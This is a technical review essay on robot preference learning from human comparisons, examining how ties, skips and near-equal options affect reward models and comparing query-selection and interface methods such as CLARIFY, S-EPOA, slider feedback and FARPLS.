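Simulated users ranked three options per session from a set of ten. Each option had a true value between 0 and 1, and in the most extreme condition users tied options whose values were less than 0.10 apart. One of the two methods returns a single ranking, and it put 41.8 per cent of the options in their correct rank without ties and 33.5 per cent with ties. The other method returns a spread of possible rankings, and the average probability it gave to an option's true rank fell from 35.4 per cent without ties to 28.5 per cent with ties.

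Grillo and Zappalà conclude that ties do not meaningfully degrade inference, but both figures fell by about a fifth, which seems worth caring about. It's hard to say how many ties caused the loss, because the paper's two descriptions conflict. It states that about 37 per cent of sessions contained a tie and that the average number of levels fell from 3 to 2.03. If only 37 per cent of sessions had ties, the average couldn't fall below 2.26, even if all three options shared a single level in every one of those sessions.

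In the comparison condition, which had no merge rule, the simulated users ranked even the closest options, often correctly. Pressing "about equal" loses real information when a person could have done the same, but otherwise it only replaces a guess. The study therefore measures how much ties hurt learning when people could have ranked the options. It has no condition in which the learner treats the tie itself as evidence.

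### When the threshold is wrong

Many designers will fix δ in advance, as the main 2019 simulations did. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true threshold is 1. A program that assumes δ = 0.5 eventually learns a gap of 1.59, because it treats ties as stronger evidence of equality than they are. A program that assumes δ = 2 predicts more ties than occur and learns a gap of 2.94. Neither error reverses the order of the two options, but the distortion varies with the size of the gap, so it can still change how the program weighs one feature against another.

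The error can be much larger when people have different thresholds. Two owners might value a fast reach equally, with a gap of 2, while one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 3. The second owner presses "about equal" 72 times in 100. A program that assumes δ = 1 for both estimates the first owner's gap correctly but estimates the second's as 0.56. It treats speed as about a quarter as important to the second owner as to the first, when the second owner is only more reluctant to choose.

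Pooling the two owners' answers and estimating one shared δ does less harm in this example, giving a gap of 1.79, but it hides the difference in how they use the button. A 2010 study, *thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys*, instead estimates a probability distribution of thresholds, which can vary between people and depend on their circumstances or on the conditions of the choice. This requires a survey with an indifference option, because forced choices don't show who would have declined to choose.

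For a household robot with one owner, it seems sensible to learn δ from that owner's answers. δ could still change during a session as the owner tires. If the owner starts pressing "about equal" to finish sooner, a model with a constant threshold will treat the later ties as evidence that the owner cares less about whatever those queries compared.

"About equal" answers are harder to handle when a query has more than two options. Bıyık and colleagues allowed ties only between pairs, because with three or more movements the user would have to say which ones they couldn't tell apart. *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice* extends Krishnan's thresholds to choices among more than two options.

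### Equal or incomparable

None of these corrections helps when the owner is torn between speed and safety. The threshold model treats every tie as a sign of a small difference in value, so a torn owner's answer can make the program's estimate of their preferences very inaccurate.

Suppose the owner can't choose between 3 units of speed and 3 units of clearance. With δ = 1, the band contains tastes in which 3 × (weight on speed) and 3 × (weight on clearance) differ by less than 1. The robot then offers 3 units of speed against 6 of clearance, and the owner still can't choose. The second band contains tastes in which 3 × (weight on speed) and 6 × (weight on clearance) differ by less than 1. The two bands cross at the origin, and every taste inside both has a weight on speed of at most 1 and a weight on clearance of at most 0.67.

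The owner may be unable to choose because they care a great deal about both, but the program has inferred that they care little about either. Fixing the overall size of the weights, as the 2019 simulations did, prevents that inference, but the program will then infer a rate of exchange that the owner never endorsed.

Drago and colleagues try to solve this by giving people four answers: A is better, B is better, the two are equal, or they are incomparable. Their model also replaces the single reward with one number per objective. For each query, it takes the differences between the options on every objective and gives each answer a score:

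score for A = half the sum of the differences

score for B = minus half the sum of the differences

score for "equal" = α

score for "incomparable" = β + γ × spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the differences, multiplied by the square root of the number of objectives. It is large when one option is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The parameters α and β set how readily the person gives each answer, and γ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. An answer's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With only one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model becomes Davidson's.

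The next table shows the result for two objectives with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5 (invented values within the range the paper allows).

| A's lead on speed, on clearance | A better | B better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| +4, +4 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| +4, −4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

In the first and last rows, the differences add up to 0. A model with a single reward can't distinguish these two queries, but in theory this one can, because it predicts "equal" for the first and "incomparable" for the last.

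It does so only because the person has already separated them by choosing a button. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find options incomparable because the request is ambiguous or the information incomplete, but their model covers only conflict between objectives. If an owner presses "incomparable" because the video was too blurry, the model will treat that answer as a conflict between objectives. The evidence so far consists of proofs and a small grid-world illustration, with no human answers. The designer must also know the number of objectives in advance.

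The extra answer also makes learning harder. With two or more objectives, the authors prove that no model with the behaviour they require has a convex loss for all four answers. When a loss is convex, an algorithm that keeps reducing it reaches the best fit instead of getting stuck at a worse one. Their error bound for a fit that gets stuck contains a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink as the program collects more data.

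Even a perfect fit does not fully determine the objectives. The four answers determine their sum. With two objectives, they also determine how the options conflict, except for the scale of the conflict and which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, so a program could learn that the owner is torn without learning what they are torn between.

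Some behavioural evidence supports giving conflict its own answer. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 finding by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict. They also cite a 2022 study in which people allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a 1997 study by Ravi Dhar in which people deferred more often when the options were similarly attractive. If both conflict and similarity lead people to defer, the answers from a single "can't decide" button will mix the two.

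## What near-ties do to the trained reward, and how to select around them

When annotators are forced to guess on near-ties, some of the reward model's training labels are wrong. A skip button prevents some of these errors but leaves fewer labels to train on, as does discarding ties. Whether the button helps depends on whether the wrong labels would harm the trained policy more than the loss of labels does.

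### Wrong labels and lost labels

Suppose the kitchen robot asks 100 questions, and 40 of them are near-ties. If the owner has to choose and flips a coin on those 40, the program receives about 80 right labels and 20 wrong ones. If the owner skips them, the program receives 60 right labels and no wrong ones.

The guesses do little harm to a program that uses Bayes' rule with the correct choice model. The model treats near-tie answers as almost random, so the program barely updates on them, though the 40 questions are still wasted. The guesses are more likely to mislead a neural network trained on the same labels, because it can lower its loss by assigning different rewards to two options whose true rewards are equal. Opposite labels cancel out over hundreds of guesses on similar pairs, but with only a few guesses, the network might learn that reaches are better when the elbow swings left.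 Reinforcement learning will then train the arm to swing its elbow.

A wrong label on a near-tie should still do less damage than one on a clear pair, because the two options are worth almost the same. Experiments that add wrong labels tend not to make this distinction. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) made 10 per cent of the answers wrong in two simulated robot tasks and report that performance fell dramatically under both selection rules tested. (According to a later sentence in the paper, one rule improved with wrong answers on one task, but this is probably a mix-up with another condition.) They were presumably as likely to mislabel clear pairs as close ones, so their test may overstate the harm from people's honest guesses on near-ties.

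Losing labels matters mainly when few remain. Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY, a method that tries to ask clearer questions, by varying the number of questions and measuring how often the trained robot arm succeeded.

| Questions | Success turning a dial | Success sweeping an object into place |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| 500 | 77.3% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.5% | 68.0% |
| 2,000 | 77.8% | 68.8% |

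Losing a random half of the answers would have almost no effect for someone who planned 1,000 questions, but someone who can ask only 100 needs most of the answers. Near-ties remove the close comparisons rather than a random half, and a program needs those comparisons late in learning.

### Simulated teachers that guess or skip

To trace either harm to a trained policy, researchers need thousands of answers with known errors, so they use simulated teachers. The earlier standard was B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Kimin Lee and colleagues. It has one teacher that is always right and five with a single flaw each. Of those five, one chooses by the logistic formula, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip. The "mistake" teacher flips correct labels at a fixed rate. The "skip" teacher declines pairs in which neither clip earns much reward, and the "equal" teacher labels a pair half and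 half when the clips' total rewards, or returns, are close.

The "mistake" teacher is a poor model of someone facing near-ties, because it errs as often when comparing 1 m/s with 8 m/s as when comparing 4.9 m/s with 5.1 m/s. If it flips a tenth of the labels, a logistic model fitted to many answers about one pair can't learn a reward gap above ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, however large the true gap is.

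For S-EPOA, Mu and colleagues wrote a teacher that errs only on close comparisons. It labels a pair at random when

|return of trajectory 1 − return of trajectory 2| < ε × recent average return

and correctly otherwise. The average covers the last ten trajectories. If it is 500 and ε is 0.3, the teacher flips a coin whenever the returns differ by less than 150.

This rule compares the whole trajectories that the two clips came from, because Mu and colleagues argue that people judge policies by their overall effectiveness. But their own labellers saw only 1.5-second clips. Even if one clip showed a stumble and the other a clean stride, the teacher would choose between them at random if the two trajectories had similar totals.

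CLARIFY's teacher uses the clips themselves, and it skips close pairs instead of guessing:

|return of clip 1 − return of clip 2| < ε × clip length × average reward per step

With 50 steps, an average reward of 4 and ε = 0.5, it skips any pair whose returns differ by less than 100. Mu and colleagues call ε the "skip rate" here and the "error rate" in the S-EPOA work, but in both it is a threshold. The share of pairs that fall below it depends on which questions the program asks.

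S-EPOA's teacher never declines, and CLARIFY's never errs. When Mu and colleagues gave real labellers a skip button, the labellers did both.

### S-EPOA: pairs from different skills

Mu and colleagues designed S-EPOA for a robot that learns while it practises. Before the first question, the robot trains without any task reward to learn a range of skills. A skill is a short list of numbers that the policy takes as an extra input, so one policy can make the robot move in many ways. The training signal is high when the robot reaches states typical of its current skill but unusual overall, which makes the skills differ from one another.

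A second network then predicts the total reward that each skill would earn under the current reward model. To choose a question, the program draws many pairs of clips made by different skills and scores each pair:

score = (1 + difference in predicted reward between the skills) × (1 + disagreement among the reward models)

The program scales both quantities from 0 to 1, collects answers about the pairs with the highest scores, retrains the reward model and repeats.

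A pair scores 1 × 2 = 2 if it has the greatest disagreement but no difference between the skills, or the greatest difference but no disagreement. A pair halfway up both scales scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Multiplying the two values is a reasonable way to avoid both near-ties, which disagreement sampling tends to favour, and questions with obvious answers.

However, the difference comes from a single estimate of the reward, so an informative choice between speed and clearance can be scored as a near-tie. The question may still be asked if disagreement is high.

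With ε = 0.3, the simulated teacher could distinguish more of S-EPOA's pairs than of those chosen by disagreement alone. The teacher guesses on the pairs it can't distinguish, so about half of them get wrong labels.

| Task | Distinguishable, disagreement | Distinguishable, S-EPOA | Implied wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 33% | 48% | 34% → 26% |
| Walker run | 24% | 46% | 38% → 27% |
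| Quadruped walk | 36% | 38% | 32% → 31% |
| Quadruped run | 25% | 29% | 37% → 36% |

S-EPOA also trained better policies than four rivals in most of the tests, but fewer wrong labels can't be the whole reason. Mu and colleagues compared S-EPOA's parts in detail on quadruped run, where the new score barely reduced the number of wrong labels. Practising skills beforehand improved the policy there under either selection rule. That practice lasted 500,000 to a million steps, depending on the task, compared with 9,000 for the pretraining in PEBBLE, one of the rivals. S-EPOA also learned faster on quadruped run when the teacher made no errors. Mu and colleagues credit its distinguishable questions, but an errorless teacher labels a near-tie as accurately as any other pair, so something other than fewer wrong labels must explain the advantage, perhaps the more varied movements.

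S-EPOA's lead also depends on how many questions the program asks. With ε = 0.3, its average return after 500 questions was 444, against 404 for a rival method called SURF. After 2,000 questions, the averages were 507 and 488. After 10,000, they were 569 and 468, but S-EPOA's return had a standard deviation of 197.

### CLARIFY: learning from skips

Mu and colleagues built CLARIFY for offline learning, in which the program has a fixed collection of recorded movements and can't generate new ones. CLARIFY therefore has to find clear pairs among those recordings.

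CLARIFY trains an encoder, a network that converts each clip into a point described by 16 numbers. The aim is to place clips far apart if people can easily choose between them and close together if they can't. Two losses do most of this work. The ambiguity loss is

average distance between skipped pairs − average distance between answered pairs

so training pulls skipped pairs together and pushes answered ones apart. A skip gives the reward model no label, but here it helps the program choose later questions.

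Unlike the ambiguity loss, the quadrilateral loss takes into account which clip won. It compares two answered questions at a time. If the owner prefers 6 m/s over 4 m/s and 7 m/s over 3 m/s, the loss pulls the winners (6 and 7) together and the losers (4 and 3) together, and it separates each winner from the other question's loser. A set of 100 answered questions gives 4,950 pairs of questions to compare, which helps when labels are scarce.

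A single combination can draw together points with very different values. If the owner prefers 3 to 2 and 8 to 7, the loss draws 3 towards 8, although 7 is much closer to 8. Over many combinations the errors should average out, because winners tend to have higher rewards than losers. Mu and colleagues checked this with 1,000 points whose values ran from 0 to 1, treating pairs less than 0.3 apart as ambiguous. The quadrilateral loss arranged the points smoothly from high values to low.

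The paper also claims to prove that the best encoder under the ambiguity loss places every answered pair further apart than every skipped pair. The proof doesn't work as printed. It moves an answered pair slightly apart and a skipped pair slightly together, and shows that the loss falls. But the loss falls wherever the points start, so the same argument would show that no best encoder exists. In practice, a further loss limits how far the points can spread, but the proof leaves it out.

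To pick new questions, the program groups past questions by the distance between their two clips and calculates the share of each group that people answered. It then uses rejection sampling to keep more of the candidates whose distances usually led to an answer. The weight for each distance comes from two measures. The first is how far the answered share exceeds the skipped share, or zero if it doesn't, and the second is the ratio of the two shares. The program scales each measure to add up to 1 across the groups, then averages the two. The example below uses three groups and invented figures.

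| Distance | Answered before | Share of candidates | Share after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 60% | 8% |
| Medium | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| Large | 90% | 10% | 57% |

The expected share of answered questions rises from 45 to 75 per cent. The program then selects the remaining candidates on which its reward models disagree most, which restores part of its tendency to choose close pairs.

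When Mu and colleagues removed the ambiguity loss and kept the quadrilateral one, success fell from 77.5 to 71.3 per cent on the dial task and from 68.0 to 62.2 per cent on sweeping. Learning from skips therefore probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the standard deviations ranged from about 3 to 9 points. Knowing which clip won seems to matter more, since the quadrilateral loss alone achieved 62.2 per cent on sweeping and the ambiguity loss alone achieved 52.8.

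### More answers without a better policy

The next table shows the share of questions the simulated teacher answered and the results of the trained policies, at ε = 0.5. OPRL is an earlier method that selects the questions on which its reward models disagree most, and MR is a basic reward model. The results are success rates, except for walker-walk, where they are average returns.

| Task | Answered: CLARIFY, MR, OPRL | Result: CLARIFY, MR, OPRL |
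|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | 76.3%, 47.0%, 31.7% | 77.5%, 14.5%, 57.3% |
| Hammer | 62.7%, 50.3%, 12.7% | 26.8%, 0.1%, 14.8% |
| Sweep-into | 68.7%, 36.7%, 25.6% | 68.0%, 23.3%, 61.0% |
| Walker-walk | 46.9%, 36.3%, 15.6% | 796, 323, 646 |

CLARIFY gets the most answers and produces the best policies. OPRL beats MR by a wide margin even though it gets the fewest answers. On the hammer task, 1,000 questions would give OPRL about 127 labels and MR about 503. OPRL's average was higher than MR's on all nine tasks in the study, at both values of ε.

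One explanation is that the teacher's skips filtered OPRL's questions. OPRL proposed pairs on which its models disagreed, and the teacher declined the near-ties among them. The remaining pairs divided the models but had a clear answer, and the teacher labelled all of them correctly. If so, the program learned more from 127 well-chosen labels than from 503 ordinary ones. But OPRL and MR may also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions. The main text presents OPRL's ensemble of reward models as a distinguishing feature, while an appendix lists the same reward model structure for both methods.

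Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent, which makes this harder to settle. In the comparison by number of questions, "MR" has success rates of 57.33 per cent on dial-turn and 61.00 per cent on sweep-into after 1,000 questions. These are exactly OPRL's averages in the main results, where MR's are 14.46 and 23.25 per cent. The "MR" column probably shows OPRL's results under the wrong name, so it isn't safe to cite as evidence about MR without checking with the researchers.

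Mu and colleagues also state that skipping degrades MR's performance, but they report no run of MR without skips. Raising ε from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the teacher skip more pairs of any given kind, yet MR's results changed little. They fell on seven tasks and rose on two, mostly by less than a standard deviation. The appendix has better evidence of harm. Mu and colleagues say there that they used higher-quality recordings for several tasks because all the methods might otherwise have failed with this teacher.

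The experiments don't show whether near-ties would have been useful as labels, because every method had to discard them. This included LiRE, which normally records a near-tie as half a preference for each option.

Asking only the clearest questions did worse than CLARIFY's mixture. When Mu and colleagues selected the pairs most likely to get an answer, the success rate fell from 77.5 to 61.3 per cent on dial-turn and from 68.0 to 48.6 per cent on sweep-into. They suggest the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. The program may also have learned little because the pairs were too easy.

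### The test with real labellers

In the most realistic experiment, people labelled the clips, and the program trained a walking policy on their answers. Mu and colleagues ran CLARIFY and OPRL three times each, with 100 labels per run.

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the trained policy | 421 | 266 |
| Query clarity | 63% | 53% |
| Label accuracy | 87% | 67% |

With three runs per method, a difference of 10 points in clarity could easily be chance. The difference in return is roughly four times its standard error, so it is harder to attribute to chance. As in Mu and colleagues' other human experiments, the labellers were the researchers themselves. The paper doesn't mention blinding them to which method had chosen each pair.

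By a rough estimate from these figures, wrong labels explain much more of the gap between CLARIFY and OPRL than skipped questions do. Per 100 questions, CLARIFY obtained about 55 right labels, 8 wrong ones and 37 skips, while OPRL obtained about 36 right, 18 wrong and 47 skips. If the program can't tell which labels are wrong, a label that is right 87 per cent of the time carries at most 0.44 bits of information, and one that is right 67 per cent of the time carries at most 0.08. CLARIFY's labels therefore carry at most about 28 bits per 100 questions, and OPRL's about 4. The difference in skips accounts for a factor of only 1.2, and the difference in accuracy for a factor of more than 5.

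This calculation assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. If all the errors came from random guesses on near-ties, and the program could identify those pairs, the totals would be about 47 and 18 bits. Accuracy would still account for more of the difference than skips would.

On the same walking task, the simulated teacher answered only 16 per cent of OPRL's questions, all correctly, while the human labellers answered 53 per cent and got a third of those wrong. The two tests used different numbers of questions, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The simulated teacher skips every near-tie, whereas people answer many of them, some wrongly. A method that copes well with skips in simulation may therefore work poorly with human answers.

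Both papers also use simulated teachers that suit their methods. S-EPOA's teacher guesses when two trajectories have similar returns, and S-EPOA favours skills whose trajectories have different predicted returns. CLARIFY's teacher skips based on the difference in return, and CLARIFY trains an encoder to predict those skips. If real owners skip because they are torn or tired, S-EPOA's score cannot adjust. CLARIFY can learn from their skips, but it will treat a tired owner's skip as evidence that two clips are alike.

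### Different motions, uncertain places

A program can also select pairs of clips that differ visibly, without estimating rewards. Ni and colleagues do this for robot arms. Their program first keeps the 30 per cent of candidate pairs with the most movement, measured by how widely the positions of the robot's hand are spread. For each remaining clip, it finds the main axis along which the hand travelled, then selects the pairs whose axes differ most in direction.

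These pairs should look different, but they can still have the same reward. The method can also reject pairs that people would find easy to compare because they can see the difference at once. The calculation of the main axis ignores the order of the positions, so a hand moving towards a door handle and one moving away along the same line have the same axis, and the program would count the motions as similar.

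Ni and colleagues added their method to two existing algorithms and raised average success across six simulated tasks from 53 to 86 per cent with one and from 54 to 97 per cent with the other. Part of the gain came from a separate addition that rewards the robot for exploring places it has rarely visited but that appear often in labelled clips. The labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with more reward, so there were no labelling errors for easier questions to prevent. The method more likely helped because clips with plenty of movement gave the reward model more information about the task. No one has tested whether people find these pairs easier to compare.

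*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose where the compared sequences start. Its program learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. The question in each comparison is which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. The logistic formula is the same, but with the log probability the world model gives each sequence in place of the reward. The program starts more of its sequences in situations where several copies of the model disagree, then takes random actions. This favors situations the model predicts poorly, but doesn't directly favor pairs of equally realistic sequences.

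After 100,000 labels on a small sliding-tile puzzle, the model trained with this rule had about half the prediction error of one trained with uniform sampling (0.21 against 0.42). On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, uniform sampling made a pretrained model worse and RENEW improved it. On mazes the two rules did about equally well. A program gave the answers by comparing each sequence with the true outcome. A person might find some of these comparisons hard, because both sequences may be wrong in different ways where the model is poor.

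### Changing the choice model

The other approach is to correct the formula that predicts how hard a question is. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when they have too little in common to compare. They represent the person's ideal and every option as points in a space, and assume that judgements become noisier as options get further from the ideal. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the ideal to the two options,

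P(person picks option 1) = logistic((d₂² − d₁²) / (σ × √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴)))

where "logistic" is the same curve as in the standard choice model and σ sets the overall noise. Suppose the owner's ideal speed is 8 m/s, the robot's current estimate is 7, and σ is 0.3. The next table gives the chance that the owner picks the better speed, for pairs centred on the estimate.

| Query | Kitchen example's logistic model | Nadagouda and colleagues' model |
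|---|---|---|
| 6.9 against 7.1 m/s | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 6 against 8 m/s | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 4 against 10 m/s | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0 against 14 m/s | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Under the new model, the best questions compare options that are a moderate distance apart. The program constructs such a question instead of searching a list. It centres the pair on its current estimate so that both answers are equally likely, separates the options in the direction where that estimate is most uncertain, and searches for the best distance. If it can only ask about existing items, it looks for a pair close to this ideal question.

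Nadagouda and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, on summaries of Reddit posts and on the tuning of a simulated wheeled robot. The program learned faster from constructed questions than from random ones. On the summaries, the approximate search predicted preferences about as well as a full search in much less time, though the test covered only one randomly chosen user. None of the tests checked whether people's errors follow the new formula.

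They may not do so for near-ties, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two options' distances from the ideal. For an owner whose ideal is 8 m/s, it gives the same 97 per cent chance of a correct choice for 8 against 8.1 as for 8 against 6. As the program becomes more certain, it moves its options closer together, so it will eventually offer speeds that no owner can tell apart and treat the answers as reliable. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the denominator would prevent this, because a small enough difference would then always produce a near-random choice.

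## Asking in a different form

Even with better pairs and better choice models, the person still watches two options and picks one. Other researchers have changed this task by asking how strong the preference is or what it is based on, or by adding something to the display that makes differences easier to notice. Most of these changes help because the program learns more from each easy question, where the person has a clear preference, and so needs to ask fewer hard ones. They don't make near-ties any easier to answer.

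### How much better?

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the buttons with a slider. The user watches two movements and drags the slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. The midpoint means no preference and counts as 0, and the two ends count as 1 and −1. The program assumes that the position is proportional to the reward gap until the slider reaches the end:

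position = reward gap / (α × largest possible gap)

The parameter α describes how large a gap has to be before the user moves the slider to the end of the scale. For the kitchen owner whose ideal speed is 8 m/s, the largest possible gap between speeds from 0 to 10 m/s is 8. When they compare 4 with 6 m/s, the gap is 2, so they move the slider to 0.25 if their α is 1 and to 0.5 if it is 0.5. Since α isn't known in advance, the program estimates it along with the weights. It also allows for random error in where the user puts the slider.

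An "about equal" answer suggests that the person's tastes lie near the line where the two options are exactly equal. A slider set partway towards one option suggests that they lie near a different line, where that option is better by a certain amount. Any slider answer short of the ends can therefore be as specific as a tie. With buttons, the program gets such a specific answer only when the two options happen to be about equal.

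In a driving simulation with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with three buttons, one of them "about equal". After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the match between learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the buttons, where 1 is perfect. But the simulated buttons worked like a slider with only three positions, so any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 became "about equal". With an α of 1, the kitchen owner would usually call 4 and 7 m/s a tie. A real person with that taste would surely pick 7, so the simulation probably overstates the slider's advantage.

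Wilde and colleagues also ran two online studies in which people trained a Fetch robot to serve a drink. In the first, 18 people used both formats on random questions, but only the slider on questions chosen by information gain. In the second, 14 people used both formats on questions chosen by information gain. After each set of ten questions, people saw the best movement under the learned reward and rated how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten extra slider questions so the researchers could check how well each learned reward predicted their answers.

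Rewards learned from slider answers made better predictions in both studies (p < 0.001). However, the program also learns from these answers how a person uses a slider, which would help it predict more slider answers even if it learned nothing more about the person's tastes. People liked the movements from both methods about equally. The buttons did slightly better with random questions and the slider slightly better with information gain, but neither difference was statistically significant. People found the buttons easier than the slider (p < 0.01) and about as expressive.

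The slider had 21 positions, but people probably can't use it that precisely. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the slider error at 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulation. With that much error, a slider left at 0.5 could easily mean anything from 0.15 to 0.85. They conclude that the improvement in learning outweighs the slider being slightly harder to use. That seems right for predicting answers, but the studies show no clear improvement in the robot's behaviour to justify the extra effort.

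### Which pair is easier?

People who can't put a number on a preference may still be able to tell which of two preferences is stronger. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to design a question called a distinguishability query. Labellers see two pairs of movements, choose the pair that is easier to distinguish, and then say which movement they prefer in that pair only.

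Suppose the kitchen robot can reach for a plate in two ways. The slow way is always decent. The fast way is excellent half the time and clumsy the other half. The owner prefers excellent to decent and decent to clumsy, but that ranking doesn't determine which way the robot should use.

| Rewards: excellent, decent, clumsy | Slow way | Fast way, on average | Pair with the larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
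| 10, 6, 0 | 6 | 5 | Decent against clumsy |
| 10, 4, 0 | 4 | 5 | Excellent against decent |

Ordinary comparisons can barely separate these two owners, because both nearly always give the same answers. The logistic model predicts 98.2 per cent correct answers at a gap of 4 and 99.8 per cent at a gap of 6, a difference that would take hundreds of repeated questions to detect. A distinguishability query compares the gaps directly. It presents "excellent against decent" beside "decent against clumsy", and the owner's answer indicates which gap is larger. If the second gap is larger, the robot should use the slow way.

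The program also needs a choice model for this answer. A simple one uses the logistic formula with the sizes of the two gaps in place of the two rewards. The gaps here are 4 and 6, so the owner names the larger one 88 times in 100, and a program that assigned equal probability to both owners moves from 0.50 to 0.88 after one answer. The owner's judgement of the easier pair then adds very little, because the order is already known.

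When one of the pairs is a near-tie, the labeller can skip it, and the program still learns that its gap is probably the smaller of the two. A forced choice on that pair would have produced a guess. But if the two gaps are about the same size, choosing between the pairs is itself a near-tie. Feng and colleagues select their queries to balance informativeness and ease, which should make such cases less common.

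The word "distinguish" is also ambiguous. An owner whose ideal is 8 m/s can easily see that reaches at 6 and 10 m/s are different, yet has no preference between them. If they name this pair because the movements look different, the program will infer a large reward gap where there is none. Labellers need to be asked which *preference* is clearer, though some will probably still judge how different the movements look.

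Feng and colleagues report potential for faster learning on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks, where the strength of a preference affects which behaviour is best. Their claim about effort is harder to assess. The abstract of *Comparing Comparisons* says only that the format "is expected to" reduce the labeller's load, whereas the lay summary says the questions are easier to answer. To produce one preference label, the labeller must watch up to four clips and answer twice. With the nine-second handovers from the CMA-ES-IG study, that would be up to 36 seconds of watching instead of 18.

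People sometimes find it hard to judge difficulty, too. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) used a similar question for image labelling, asking annotators to compare how uncertain they were about two images. One annotator found this comparison easier than labelling the images for the first two labelling questions, but difficult for the third.

### What drove the choice?

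Several years before the slider, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people for a reason as well as a choice. The person picks one of two movements and then says which feature was most responsible for the preference. They assume that people are more likely to name a feature the more it contributes to the reward gap between the movements. A feature's contribution is the absolute value of its weight times the difference in that feature. The program then uses both answers together to update the weights.

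Suppose one reach is 3 units faster than the other and also stays 3 units further from the wine glass. The owner either gives speed a weight of 2 and clearance a weight of 1, or the reverse. Both kinds of owner almost always pick the better reach, so the program learns almost nothing from the choice. But speed contributes 6 to the first owner's gap and clearance contributes 3, while the reverse is true for the second owner. If people name features according to the logistic formula, each owner names the feature they care about more 95 times in 100. The program learns as much as it would from asking the owner to choose between the fast reach and the safe one, and the owner doesn't have to make that trade-off.

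Basu and colleagues tested this with ten students, who taught a simulated car to drive. Each student answered 20 ordinary comparisons and 20 with an added feature query. In ten new situations, the students then chose between the car's movements under the two learned rewards. They chose the movements from the reward learned with feature queries 74 per cent of the time, and also rated them as closer to what they wanted.

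This is better evidence than a prediction score, because people judged the behaviour itself. But although both methods had the same number of questions, students gave up to 40 answers with the feature queries and only 20 without, so it's unclear whether the extra question beats asking more comparisons. The students didn't seem to mind the extra work. On a seven-point scale, they rated its help in making comparisons at 6.3 on average.

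A small pilot suggests that people may choose more accurately when a comparison comes with a question about features. Basu and colleagues estimated how sensitive people's choices were to the reward gap, and got 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. At a gap of 0.5, that would raise the share of correct choices from 69 to 94 per cent. As they point out, the feature question may have little to do with the improvement. Their program picks pairs that differ in only a few features, so that people can name one, and such pairs may be easier to compare anyway.

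People can't easily name one feature when several contribute about equally, so Basu and colleagues added an "I don't know" button. In simulation, the button raised the probability that the program assigned to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the program also took the button into account in choosing its questions, that probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues suspect the cause was volume removal, their rule for choosing questions, which the 2019 work on easy questions later showed to be flawed. A learner that models "I don't know" answers correctly can still do badly if it chooses questions by the wrong rule.

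Feature queries require named features that people understand, and a neural network reward model generally has none. Later work has pursued the idea for robots that do have suitable features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites 2024 work in which Peng and colleagues also ask which features make a movement preferable. In its own method, the robot instead tells the person which feature to look at.

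### Pointing out the difference

Telling people where to look only makes sense if they would otherwise miss something. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) found signs that people do miss things. In a formative study (a small study that guides a design), 12 people aged 19 to 28 compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm picked up a can and put it in a bin. They then watched recordings of their own sessions and explained their thinking.

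Everyone named safety or efficiency as the top priority, but people had trouble settling on criteria, overlooked details and lost focus. One participant first thought it essential that the robot didn't knock the can over, because the robot might not be able to pick it up afterwards. Then he saw the robot push a can down and grab it anyway, and he changed his mind. His early and late answers followed different standards, and a program that fits a single reward to all of them would treat the change as noise.

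The FARPLS interface shows the usual pair of videos, but also highlights the features on which a movement is most unusual and marks the matching moments so that people can replay them. It starts with varied pairs to help people form their criteria, then adjusts the order based on how familiar they are with the movements, how difficult the pairs are and how much people disagree about them. It also monitors consistency and gives feedback on progress. The answer is still a choice between two options, so the reward learner doesn't need to change.

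Lyu and colleagues compared FARPLS with a conventional interface in a study of 42 people, each of whom used one interface to judge 105 pairs. With FARPLS, labels were significantly more consistent, and people found it easier to form criteria and notice details. They also took significantly longer per pair. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly, but if half the people used each interface, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate increase in effort. Because FARPLS differs from the conventional interface in several ways, the comparison also can't show whether the highlights, the order of the pairs or the feedback made the labels more consistent.

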